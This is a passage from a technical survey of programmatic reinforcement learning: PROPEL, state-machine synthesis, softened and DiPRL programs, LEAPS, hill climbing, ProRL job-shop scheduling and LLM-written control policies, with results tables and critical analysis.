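Verma and colleagues trained with 25 random seeds on each of five TORCS tracks. They used DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients), a policy gradient method for continuous actions, as their neural baseline because PPO and another popular method, TRPO, never learned to complete these tracks. PROPEL also used DDPG for its gradient steps and, in the main experiment, started from a hand-written PID controller.

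The table gives the median across seeds of each seed's best lap time in a three-lap race, in seconds, followed by the share of seeds that crashed. "Crash" in place of a lap time means more than half of the seeds crashed. The last two rows are for PROPEL started from DDPG networks instead of the PID controller.

| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
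| Hand-written PID | 312.92 / 0% | 322.59 / 0% | 244.19 / 0% | 340.29 / 0% | 402.89 / 0% |
| DDPG network | 78.82 / 24% | 89.71 / 28% | 101.06 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| One-shot program | 108.25 / 24% | 126.80 / 28% | 163.25 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| One-shot tree (VIPER) | 83.60 / 24% | 87.53 / 28% | 110.57 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| PROPEL program | 93.67 / 4% | 119.17 / 4% | 147.28 / 12% | 124.58 / 16% | 256.59 / 16% |
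| PROPEL tree | 78.33 / 4% | 79.39 / 4% | 109.83 / 16% | 118.80 / 24% | 236.01 / 36% |
| PROPEL program, DDPG start | 97.76 / 12% | 108.06 / 8% | 140.48 / 48% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| PROPEL tree, DDPG start | 78.47 / 16% | 85.46 / 4% | crash / 56% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |

The one-shot methods had the same crash rates as the DDPG networks on every track, probably because a program can't learn to finish a race from a network that never learned to. PROPEL crashed much less often and beat the corresponding one-shot method on every track.

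The median lap times make the networks look slower than they are when they finish, because Verma and colleagues count a crash as an infinite lap time. On Aalborg, ten of the 25 networks crashed, so the median of 101.06 seconds is the third-slowest time among the fifteen that finished. PROPEL's trees had a median of 109.83 seconds with only four crashes. The networks that finished were clearly faster on this track, but PROPEL's trees were more reliable. On G-Track the two medians are only half a second apart, too little to show that the trees were faster.

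The last two rows help separate the effect of taking turns from that of the PID controller. On G-Track, PROPEL's programs were about ten seconds faster than one-shot programs even when they started from DDPG networks, and half as many crashed. E-Road shows a similar improvement. On Aalborg, the programs got faster but crashed more often, and more than half of the trees crashed. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, the crash rates were as bad as those of the networks. Taking turns can evidently improve a usable starting point, but it didn't fix a bad one, and the successes on the two hardest tracks depended on the PID controller.

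That controller is very slow but never crashed. PROPEL made it much faster, about four times faster on G-Track with trees, but introduced some crashes. Someone who cares mainly about safety might prefer the slower controller. Starting from a PID controller also adds human knowledge beyond the ready-made PID components in the language.

Two standard control tasks give stronger evidence that alternation itself helps, because the neural baseline learned both reliably. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, the network scored 97.16, the one-shot program 66.98 and PROPEL's program 95.63. The hand-written starting controller scored 0.59, so it can't have contributed much. On Pendulum, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the network scored −132.70, the one-shot program −435.71, PROPEL's program −187.71 and PROPEL's trees −139.09. Since PROPEL found far better programs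 in the same kind of language, much of the one-shot programs' shortfall on these tasks came from copying the wrong teacher rather than from limits on what the language could express.

### A teacher for state machines

A neural network is poorly suited to being the teacher for a state machine, because a list of states and actions doesn't show when the mode should change. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of teacher, which produces a separate plan for each starting position. Each plan is a fixed list of actions and durations, without loops or conditions. For a car leaving a tight parking space, a plan might be to drive forward and left for one second, back and right for another, and then forward and left again. A numerical optimiser can find such a plan fairly easily if it has the equations of motion,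 but the plan only suits the starting position it was made for.

Many plans may solve the same problem, and some are much easier to turn into a state machine than others. If the plan for one starting position uses several short shuffles and the plan for another uses one long curve, a small state machine can't easily reproduce both. Inala and colleagues therefore penalise the teacher for straying from the current student. For each starting position, the teacher looks for the plan τ that maximises

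100·R(τ) + log p(τ | π).

R(τ) is 0 if the plan τ reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise, and p(τ | π) is the probability that the current state machine π would produce that plan. During training, each number in the state machine is a bell-shaped distribution instead of a fixed value, so the state machine can produce different plans with different probabilities. Computing these probabilities exactly is too hard, so the algorithm samples plans from the state machine, keeps the ten that best combine probability and reward, and moves the new plan closer to them.

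The student then learns from the finished plans in two stages. First, it clusters segments, which are stretches of constant behaviour, into modes. The algorithm estimates the probability that each segment belongs to each mode, sets each mode's action to a weighted average of its segments, then re-estimates the probabilities, and repeats this a few times. Second, it runs a discrete search for the conditions that trigger a change of mode. For each pair of modes, it looks for a test that becomes true when the plans switch between them and stays false until then. It builds the test by adding comparisons such as "distance to the front car ≤ 0.31" one at a time, and numerically tunes the cutoff for every comparison it tries.

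Inala and colleagues illustrate two rounds of this process from two starting positions. The teacher's plans score a perfect 0 from both positions in both rounds, while the student's scores improve from −0.30 and −0.36 in the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 in the second. The teacher's reward could not increase, so the teacher helped by finding solutions that the student could copy more easily.

For the parking task, the result is this state machine, the original of the simplified one shown earlier:

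```
start:                             go to mode 1
mode 1 (speed 2.4, steer 0.35):    if distance to front car <= 0.31, go to mode 2
                                   if x <= -1.13, go to mode 3
mode 2 (speed -2.0, steer -0.09):  if distance to rear car <= 0.33, go to mode 1
mode 3 (speed 1.6, steer -0.35):   if heading <= 1.58, stop
```

The car shuffles between modes 1 and 2 until its sideways position x shows that it can leave the space. Mode 3 then steers right until the heading is 1.58 radians, about a quarter turn, which puts the car parallel to the lane. The program doesn't fix the number of shuffles, so the car can make more of them when the space is tighter.

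The algorithm needed two rounds for parking and 13 for steering a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course. Inala and colleagues also tried optimising the whole state machine numerically without a teacher, but the results were mostly poor even on the training problems. They attribute this to the many local optima that a state machine's structure creates. The teacher has an advantage because it can solve each starting position separately, while direct optimisation has to find one state machine for all of them.

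The method also requires more knowledge than ordinary reinforcement learning does. It needs the equations of motion and assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state. Inala and colleagues suggest learning the equations from data when they are unknown.

A bigger limitation is the number of modes. None of their tasks needs more than four, and they say that larger state machines would require different algorithms. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) similarly criticizes state machines because their complexity can grow with the square of the number of states. Four modes have 12 possible transitions between them, and ten modes have 90. The number of possible sets of transitions grows much faster, from about 4,000 with four modes to more than 10²⁷ with ten.

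A state machine with few modes can do more if each mode is more capable. In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) build state machines in which every mode is a program and a high-level policy chooses the next mode. A single mode can then carry out a complicated behaviour, but a reader has to understand each program as well as the transitions between them.

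## Can a program be optimised without a neural teacher?

Every method described so far trains the program to imitate a teacher. Training on reward alone avoids the drawbacks of imitation but loses the teacher's step-by-step guidance. To replace that guidance, some researchers relax the program to make it differentiable. Others train a network to embed programs in a continuous space and search that space, or edit the program text directly and keep the edits that raise the return.

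### Softening a branch

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, work with a small language. A program is either a controller C or "if B then C else E", where E is another program of the same kind and B tests whether a weighted sum of the state's features is above zero. A hard branch has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the weights either leaves the action alone or switches it outright. Qiu and Zhu therefore replace the choice with a blend:

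output = σ(b)·C + (1 − σ(b))·E,

where b is the weighted sum and σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when b is 0. Every weight now has a small, smooth effect on the action, so a policy gradient method can train the program as if it were a network.

The blend can behave very differently from the program it stands for. Suppose a cart should stay at the centre of a track, d is its distance to the right of the centre, and each push moves it by the size of the push. The program is "if d > 0 then push −1 else push 1". At d = 0.2 the sigmoid is 0.55, so the softened program pushes by 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 1, or −0.10. The cart moves to 0.10, then to 0.05, and settles at the centre. The hard program pushes by −1, so the cart moves to −0.8, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating between the two. If the penalty at each step is the square of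 the distance, the total over ten steps is about 0.05 with the softened program and 3.4 with the hard one. Training has found a gentle proportional controller, whose pushes shrink as the cart nears the centre, and rounding the sigmoid to 0 or 1 removes it.

Larger weights bring the two versions closer together. If the test uses 20·d instead of d, the sigmoid at 0.2 is 0.98 and the push is −0.96, so rounding changes little. But the sigmoid is almost flat there, so the gradient used to improve the program is nearly zero.

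The learner treats program structure the same way. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as between stopping at a controller and adding another branch, the learner gives each option a trainable weight, and the weights add up to one. If the controller has a weight of 0.6 and the longer program 0.4, the action is 60% of the controller's action plus 40% of the longer program's. This produces a single large policy that contains every program up to a depth limit. Evaluating it can take a lot of computation, since the number of operations may grow exponentially with the depth.

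Training alternates between updating the parameters and updating the shares, holding the other fixed each time. When the reward stops improving, the algorithm goes through the program from the top, keeps the option with the largest share at each choice, and trains the resulting program's parameters a little longer.

### How much of the policy is still neural?

Qiu and Zhu tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" that must reach one of three goals in a maze. Their program for the maze has three branches, and each branch mixes ready-made skills:

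```
if   (weighted sum 1) > 0: 95% up,   5% left
elif (weighted sum 2) > 0: 95% left, 5% right
else:                      13% down, 87% right
```

The skills "up", "down", "left" and "right" are neural networks that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand. The program doesn't need a teacher for the maze, but it relies on these networks for walking, and a reader can follow only the program's steering.

The table gives the robot's final distance from its goal as a fraction of the starting distance, averaged over ten random seeds. The second column shows results for a recurrent network that combines the same kind of ready-made skills. The third is for a program that imitates that network, and the last is for a program whose controllers are linear formulas instead of neural skills.

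| Task | Program from reward | Network with skills | Imitating program | Program without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Ant Random Goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Pusher | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Training on reward clearly beat imitation, even though Qiu and Zhu also softened the imitating programs to make the comparison fair. Without the neural skills (last column), the ant barely got closer to its goal, so most of the difficulty of these tasks lies in those skills, which aren't readable programs.

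The search over structures took surprisingly few steps. On Ant Random Goal, finding the structure and then training the extracted program took a total of 3.5 million steps, compared with 4 million for training a program with the same structure from scratch. The maze was the exception, taking 8 million steps compared with 4 million from scratch.

### DiPRL: settling on one structure during training

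Qiu and Zhu reported that their extracted programs recovered the performance of the full blend. But those programs kept the sigmoids in their branches, so only their structure was discrete. In the paper that introduced DiPRL, Hu and colleagues reran the method with hard thresholds in the final program, and performance fell sharply. On the ant maze, the blend scored 363.44 and the program with hard thresholds scored −506.32. Fine-tuning used half of the training budget and raised the score only to −223.58.

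Their analysis concentrates on the discarded structures. If m is the total share that these structures held in the blend, the change in return is

J(rounded) − J(blend) = E[ m·(Q_keep − Q_del) ] / (1 − γ).

Q_keep and Q_del are the average values of acting on the kept and the deleted structures in a given state, and E is the average over the states that the rounded program visits. Rounding does little harm if m is small, regardless of the value of the deleted structures.

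DiPRL therefore pushes m towards zero while training is still going on. It measures how undecided the blend is by the entropy

H = −Σ p_d·log p_d,

where p_d is the share of the structure with depth d. In this language the depth fixes the structure, because a program can only grow by adding one more "else if". Two structures with shares of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, shares of 96% and 4% give about 0.17, and a single structure gives 0. The quantity that DiPRL maximises is

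L = E[ Σ log π(a|s)·Â ] − α·(H − H̄).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient objective, in which the advantage Â estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average in that state. The second term penalises entropy above a target H̄. The penalty weight α starts close to zero, rises while the entropy is above the target, and falls when the entropy is below it. Training can therefore explore several program structures early on but has to settle on one later.

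Committing too early lowers the score. Hu and colleagues set the target at a tenth of the maximum entropy, about 0.18 for a depth limit of 6. When they set it to zero, the average score on DoorKey fell from 0.95 to 0.61 and varied widely between runs. If the penalty is too weak, the blend commits too little. With α fixed at 0.01, the blend scored 0.62 on DoorKey, and the program extracted from it scored only 0.13.

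The table compares final scores, averaged over three seeds. Higher scores are always better. "Rounded afterwards" is Qiu and Zhu's method with hard thresholds and fine-tuning.

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | Rounded afterwards | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −62.57 | −67.83 | −89.37 | −79.93 |
| MountainCar | −98.57 | −97.13 | −171.83 | −110.79 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
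| LunarLander | 283.11 | 164.33 | 257.21 | 260.21 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780.43 | −1107.49 | −443.80 | 723.88 |
| Pusher2D | −87.07 | −87.85 | −80.36 | −78.62 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657.03 | −996.54 | −223.58 | 220.25 |

DiPRL did better than rounding afterwards on every task here, although the difference on LunarLander is well within the variation between runs. On MountainCar, rounding afterwards left programs with an average depth of 1.3, compared with 3.7 for DiPRL, which suggests that late rounding removes branches needed to solve the task. VIPER beat DiPRL on Acrobot and MountainCar, where PPO had produced a good teacher that a tree could copy. Training without a teacher helps mainly when the available teacher is bad or hard to imitate.

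Entropy can't be the whole explanation. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, Qiu and Zhu's method had already settled on one structure before rounding, with an entropy of 0.4% of the maximum, yet rounding still cut its score from 250.36 to −848.84. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the hard thresholds and to randomness in the actions. This is the same problem as with the cart at the centre of the track. DiPRL's loss has no term that sharpens the branch conditions. DiPRL still did very well on this task, but its theory doesn't explain why.

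The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues show that m is at most 1 − e^(−H), and that rounding changes the return by at most Δ·m/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest possible gap between Q_keep and Q_del. If γ is 0.99 and the entropy H equals its target of 0.18, the return can change by up to 16Δ. DiPRL usually ended far below its target. At the highest entropy it reached on the discrete-action tasks, the bound is about 0.7Δ.

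The method also needs a language whose programs can be blended. DiPRL's language has branches but no loops. A policy without loops can still repeat actions, because the agent runs it again at every time step and similar states trigger similar actions. But the policy keeps no record of its progress through a task, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL may produce a mediocre program when a task needs loops.

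### LEAPS: a map of programs

Karel programs do have loops, and LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis) avoids their jumps by searching a smoother space. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. They first train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns each program into a vector (a list of numbers) and a decoder network turns the vector back into a program. If similar programs get similar vectors, a search can take small steps between vectors, which it can't do between the programs themselves.

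The training data are 50,000 random programs with an average length of 18 tokens, which have nothing to do with any particular task. The networks learn from three losses:

- The decoder has to reproduce the text of the original program.
- The reproduced program has to act like the original. The score is the fraction of steps before the first different action, so a copy that goes wrong at the seventh of ten steps gets 0.6.
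- A further network has to predict the program's actions from the vector and the current state.

The training includes losses on behaviour because a program's text is a poor guide to what it does. For example, "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" do the same thing even though their text differs.

To solve a task, LEAPS searches the vectors with the cross-entropy method, which needs no gradient:

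1. Draw a batch of vectors from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Decode each vector into a program.
3. Run the programs and record their returns.
4. Move the distribution towards the vectors that did best, and repeat.

Once the map exists, LEAPS can reuse it for every task in the same language.

The alternative was to train a network to write a program token by token for each task. Trivedi and colleagues tested both methods on reproducing the behaviour of a hidden program with one loop and three conditionals. LEAPS scored 0.57 out of a maximum of 1.1, and the token-by-token method scored 0.16. The token-by-token method mostly produced long strings of actions, probably because each correct action was rewarded immediately, while a loop earned no reward until it was complete.

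LEAPS produced these average returns over five seeds on six Karel tasks. One neural policy takes the whole grid as input, and the other takes only the five yes-or-no perceptions that the programs use.

| Task | Network, whole grid | Network, same perceptions | VIPER tree | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| TopOff | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
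| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Harvester | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

StairClimber suits the language well because a loop around four actions solves it. A decision tree, which has no loops and only a single-step view of the stairs, hardly scored. The lead on FourCorner is weak evidence because the standard deviation there was 0.40. Trivedi and colleagues also reported that LEAPS's programs kept working on much larger grids where the networks failed, and other researchers have since re-tested this result.

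Harvester, in which the robot must pick up a marker from every cell, shows the typical weakness of a learned map. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a correct program by hand, but it is longer and more complex than most of the random programs in the training set. The decoder rarely produces programs unlike those it was trained on, so a search in its space can miss a solution that the language easily allows.

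### Chaining programs from the map

LEAPS also gives each program a single score, so a program with a good first half and a useless second half looks like a mediocre one. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds on LEAPS with a method called HPRL. A high-level policy chooses a vector, the decoder turns it into a program, and the robot runs that program to its end before the policy chooses the next vector. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train this policy because each choice has its own reward. The finished solution is the sequence of chosen programs, which can be longer than any program in the training data.

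A fixed sequence is clumsy for tasks that repeat the same work many times. Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, developed the idea behind their earlier Program Machine Policy for such tasks. An option is a sub-policy that runs for several steps before it hands back control. Their method uses a small set of programs as options, chosen to earn reward, differ from each other and work well in succession. A high-level policy selects between them and can reuse the same program any number of times. Both frameworks can express more than LEAPS, but the decoder still has to generate each program they combine.

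### Editing the program itself

Carvalho and colleagues, in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, asked whether learning a latent space of programs was worthwhile. Their alternative is hill climbing on the program text, which needs no neural network or training. The search starts from a random program and creates variants by replacing a random part of it with a new part drawn from the grammar. If the best variant has a higher return than the current program, it becomes the current program. Otherwise, the search starts again from another random program.

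This simple search clearly outperformed both LEAPS and HPRL on Karel tasks. To find out why, Carvalho and colleagues first tested whether the learned space was smoother than the space of programs. They found that a small edit to a program preserves about as much of its behaviour as a small step between vectors, so the grammar already provides the smoothness that the autoencoder is trained to produce. They then started searches from many random points in both spaces and recorded the returns at which the searches got stuck. Searches among vectors were more likely to stop at a poor program with no better one nearby.

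LEAPS's own measurements fit the first finding. Trivedi and colleagues compared the behaviour of programs that lie close together in their space, using a scale where 1 means identical behaviour. The scores averaged 0.31, compared with 0.22 without the action-predicting network, so the extra training helps, but nearby programs still behave quite differently.

A plausible reason for the second finding is that an edit leaves the rest of the program intact. Suppose the robot's program is "while frontIsClear: move" and it needs to pick up markers on the way. One edit can change the body of the loop to "move, pickMarker" and keep the loop itself. A step between vectors may change the loop too, because the decoder rewrites the whole program. Edits can also reach any program within the size limit, including long ones like the solution to Harvester, while the decoder is more likely to produce programs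 like those it was trained on.

Hill climbing works poorly when reward arrives only after several correct changes to the program, as on DoorKey. A language model can help by proposing better changes.

### A network that writes formulas

Neural training and direct search can also be combined without a map or, for simple tasks, a teacher. *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) trains a recurrent network to write a formula one symbol at a time. Each formula controls the agent for some episodes, and the average return is the network's reward. The network learns only from the best formulas in each batch. This makes sense because the user will keep one formula and discard the network, so the average quality of its output doesn't matter.

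The approach works poorly when an agent has several motors, because one bad formula ruins the performance of the others. For these agents, Landajuela and colleagues do need a teacher, a trained neural policy. They replace its outputs with formulas one at a time, while the network still controls the remaining motors. They report that across eight benchmarks the formulas did better on average than seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

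### ProRL: scheduling a workshop

Hill climbing on Karel programs only needs to find the right structure. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which adds a separate search for the parameters. Its task is job-shop scheduling, where each job is a series of operations on particular machines, each machine can handle one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

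Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "take the job with the shortest next operation". A ProRL program chooses between five such rules as the work proceeds. One program reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
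else:
    shortest next operation first
```

AM and AO are the fractions of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure the unevenness of machine loads, remaining job times and remaining operation times. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program prioritises the job with the most work left. If ST rises to 0.9, meaning some operations are much longer than others, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60. The program then favours jobs that are nearly finished.

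The algorithm's outer loop makes several variants of the current program by replacing a branch with a new one or swapping one dispatching rule for another. Its inner loop keeps each variant's structure fixed and tunes its coefficients by Bayesian optimisation, using complete schedules as trials. The best variant replaces the current program if it gives a shorter schedule. Hu and colleagues limit the programs to a depth of 4 to keep them readable.

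Each result is a gap, which is how much longer a schedule is than the best one known. TA and DMU are standard collections of scheduling problems. "Best rule" is the best single dispatching rule for each problem, and PPO is a network that chooses between the same five rules. The neural schedulers build or improve schedules directly, and their column gives the best of their published results. CP-SAT is a conventional solver given an hour per problem.

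| Jobs × machines | Best rule | PPO | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Neural schedulers | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 6.50% | 0.02% |
| TA 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 19.18% | 14.87% | 12.70% | 2.80% |
| TA 50 × 20 | 16.57% | 16.67% | 11.86% | 7.08% | 6.70% | 2.80% |
| TA 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 1.70% | 3.90% |
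| DMU 20 × 15 | 22.84% | 23.25% | 18.31% | 13.40% | 11.30% | 1.80% |
| DMU 40 × 20 | 27.88% | 25.29% | 20.72% | 15.16% | 14.80% | 4.60% |

ProRL beat the PPO network on all of these after only 100 episodes, about 50 seconds of computing. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. PPO therefore has to assign credit among up to 2,000 decisions, while ProRL only compares whole schedules. A single return per episode was a poor guide for racing programs, but it is enough here because the programs are tiny and their leaves are rules that already work.

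The comparison favours ProRL and PPO over the fixed rules, because both were trained on the same problems they were tested on. ProRL trains a new program for every problem, so its results measure how well it searches for a schedule and give little evidence of whether a program would work on next week's orders. Some of ProRL's gain may also come from trying thousands of schedules and keeping the shortest. The best of 10,000 random programs would be a useful control. For anyone who only wants a good schedule, CP-SAT was far better on every problem size in the table except the largest.

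Hu and colleagues also prove that the best program's shortfall shrinks in proportion to c^d, where d is the program's depth. They assume that each test shrinks the diameter of the region of states it divides by a factor c, which is below 1. This assumption is demanding with five features. If four tests each halve a five-dimensional cube along a different side, the remaining region's diagonal is still 63% as long as the cube's, so the theorem guarantees little at a depth of 4.

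### The methods side by side

The table covers the main methods so far. Its figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tasks and use different units. VIPER's figures come from Hu and colleagues' runs on tasks with discrete actions. LEAPS's figure counts ten runs for each of its random programs, and ProRL's upper figure assumes one decision per operation on the largest problems.

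| Method | What it searches | What uses gradients | Teacher | Cost in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurally Directed Program Search | Program text within a sketch | Training the teacher | Network | Teacher's training, then one lap per round |
| VIPER | Decision trees | Training the teacher | Network | 2–4 million steps for the teacher, 100,000 for the tree |
| PROPEL | Programs or trees, refitted each round | The neural correction | Program plus network | New neural training every round |
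| State machines (Inala and colleagues) | Modes and switching conditions | Not the structure search | Planner | 2–13 rounds of planning with known equations of motion |
| Softened programs (Qiu and Zhu) | Blend of structures, with parameters | Structure and parameters | None, but neural skills for robots | 0.3–8 million steps |
| DiPRL | The same blend, narrowed during training | Structure and parameters | None | 0.25–6 million steps |
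| LEAPS | Vectors that decode to programs | Training the map | None | 500,000 runs before the first task, then runs for each candidate |
| HPRL | Sequences of such vectors | The map and the high-level policy | None | As LEAPS, plus reinforcement learning |
| Program options | A set of programs and their order | The high-level policy | None | Search for the set, plus reinforcement learning |
| Hill climbing | Program text | Nothing | None | Up to a million program evaluations |
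| Deep symbolic policies | Formulas | The network that writes them | Only with several motors | Several episodes per formula |
| ProRL | Program text, then its parameters | Nothing | None | 100–10,000 episodes per problem, or up to 20 million steps |

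## What changes when a language model writes the programs?

Because hill climbing edits programs at random, most of the variants it tests are useless. A large language model trained on text and code can propose changes that make sense for the task. It can also write Python or C, which removes the need to design a small grammar first. But general-purpose code is harder to analyse than a program in a restricted language, which weakens one of the main reasons for using programmatic policies.

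### The loop

Most systems of this kind work as follows:

1. A prompt describes the task, the observations and the available actions, and often includes the code of the reward function. The language model writes a policy.
2. The system runs the policy in the environment for several episodes. If the code crashes, it gets the lowest score or goes back to the model with the error message.
3. The system records the return and usually a description of what went wrong, such as "hit the ground too fast in three episodes out of ten".
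4. The best programs stay in a pool.
5. A new prompt shows the model one or more of these programs with their scores and failures. It asks for a repair, a change to the numbers, a combination of two programs or a completely different strategy. The new program goes to step 2.

Once the search is over, the chosen program runs without the language model.

This is still reinforcement learning in the sense that reward drives the search, which keeps only programs that earn a high return. But no gradient updates the policy, and the language model's weights usually stay fixed too, so only the pool of programs and the prompts change between rounds. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) compares its version, PromptPO, to REINFORCE because both rely on feedback about whole episodes.

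The language model also starts with knowledge about the task, while an ordinary agent's network starts from random weights. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the benchmark and may have included solutions to it. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a standard maze, their model reproduced the layout given in the public documentation, even without internet access, so they had to draw a new maze.

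### Better starting programs for Karel

The first of these systems uses the language model only at the start. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo for Karel programs. When the model wrote Karel directly, it often broke the grammar, and only 45% of its programs for the StairClimber task and 30% for Snake were valid. The team therefore asked for Python restricted to Karel's actions and perceptions, with no variables or extra functions, and converted it to Karel automatically. This raised the valid shares to 89% for StairClimber and 99% for Snake. The best programs improved less consistently, with the best return rising from 0.55 to 0.63 on DoorKey but staying at 0.09 on Snake.

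Hill climbing then takes over, starting from the best of these programs. Because a good program may need only a small repair, the search tests few variants at first and more later. The number of variants k follows

log₂ k = (1 − r)·log₂ 32 + r·log₂ 2048,

where r rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget. When r is 0.5, k is 256.

On DoorKey, earlier searches got stuck at a score of 0.5. One of GPT-4 Turbo's programs had a stage for each room but navigated poorly. Hill climbing repaired the navigation and reached a perfect score within about 500,000 program evaluations, while the earlier methods had not converged after a million. Each evaluation covers 32 starting positions, so 500,000 evaluations could mean 16 million episodes. The method also beat ordinary hill climbing on two new Karel tasks that Liu, Yu and colleagues invented, so memorised solutions can't explain all of its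 success.

The language model was much better at supplying a structure than at finishing the program. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four ways of having it revise its own DoorKey programs, including one that showed it which line was running at each step. Improvement levelled off within two rounds. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, and newer ones have kept improving programs for much longer on other tasks.

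### Showing the model what went wrong

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLES, which gives the model pictures of the policy's behaviour. For each program, MLES stores the code, a short rationale, the score and an image that summarises an episode. It keeps 16 programs and chooses parents mostly from the top of the ranking. Two of its four standard prompts are for finding new strategies, one by departing from the parents and the other by generalising from what they have in common. The other two include the image and are for repairing the logic or adjusting important numbers.

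The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 2,000 requests per run. In the table, a Lunar Lander score above 1 means landing successfully in every episode, and a Car Racing score of 100 means completing every track. The search without images is EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), an existing method that uses the same evolutionary framework.

| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
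|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Search without images | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES was about as good as PPO on both tasks, and the images helped most on Car Racing. But PPO got only as many episodes as MLES (10,000 for Lunar Lander and 8,000 for Car Racing), so the table doesn't show how well PPO could do with longer training. The searches used only five training cases for Lunar Lander and four for Car Racing, and every trained method did worse on new cases.

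The starting program mattered too. Without it, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.667 on Lunar Lander, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 1.013. With it, GPT-5-mini scored 1.065, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini.

EvoControl describes failures in words and statistics. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, already an old model, on the same landing task with its usual scoring, in which 200 points count as success. They compared three ways of prompting, each with about 45 requests. Showing the model programs ordered from worse to better gave an average score of 9.1, and EoH gave 6.2. Adding episode statistics, failure types and hints about the task gave 66.6. Scores varied widely between runs, and some of the improvement may come from the human knowledge in the hints rather than from the feedback.

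With about 200 requests, the third method produced a 59-line policy. A simplified part of it reads:

```
if height > 0.6:
    if vertical_speed < -1.0:          fire main engine
    if angle > 0.05 or spin > 0.1:     fire right engine
    if angle < -0.05 or spin < -0.1:   fire left engine
elif height > 0.2:
    if vertical_speed < -0.5:          fire main engine
    ...
```

The first rule that applies decides the action. If the lander is falling at 0.6 with a tilt of 0.1, it corrects the tilt at a height of 0.7 but brakes at a height of 0.3.

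This policy averaged 143.6 points against 214 for PPO, after about a million environment steps each. Guo and colleagues present its higher success rate, 70% of episodes against PPO's 60%, as better reliability on safety-critical measures, but their scores suggest that its failures were worse. If 70% of episodes scored at least 200, they contributed at least 140 points to the average. The other 30% therefore averaged 12 points or less, which suggests that many ended in crashes. Guo and colleagues give PPO's score as 214 ± 27. If 27 is the spread between episodes, most of PPO's failures fell only a little short of 200. The success rates may also differ by only one episode, seven successes against six, if they come from ten episodes, the number used to score programs during the search.

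### Newer models and larger programs

PromptPO gave Gemini 3 Pro the reward function's code, but no description of how actions change the environment. It matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments. Those 15 include ties on two randomly generated grid worlds, where neither approach found a good policy. The four failures were all MuJoCo tasks, in which the policy must choose the torque at each joint. PromptPO did well with a simulated robot arm whose actions move the gripper directly. A good controller for that arm is easier to describe in words, which may explain the difference.

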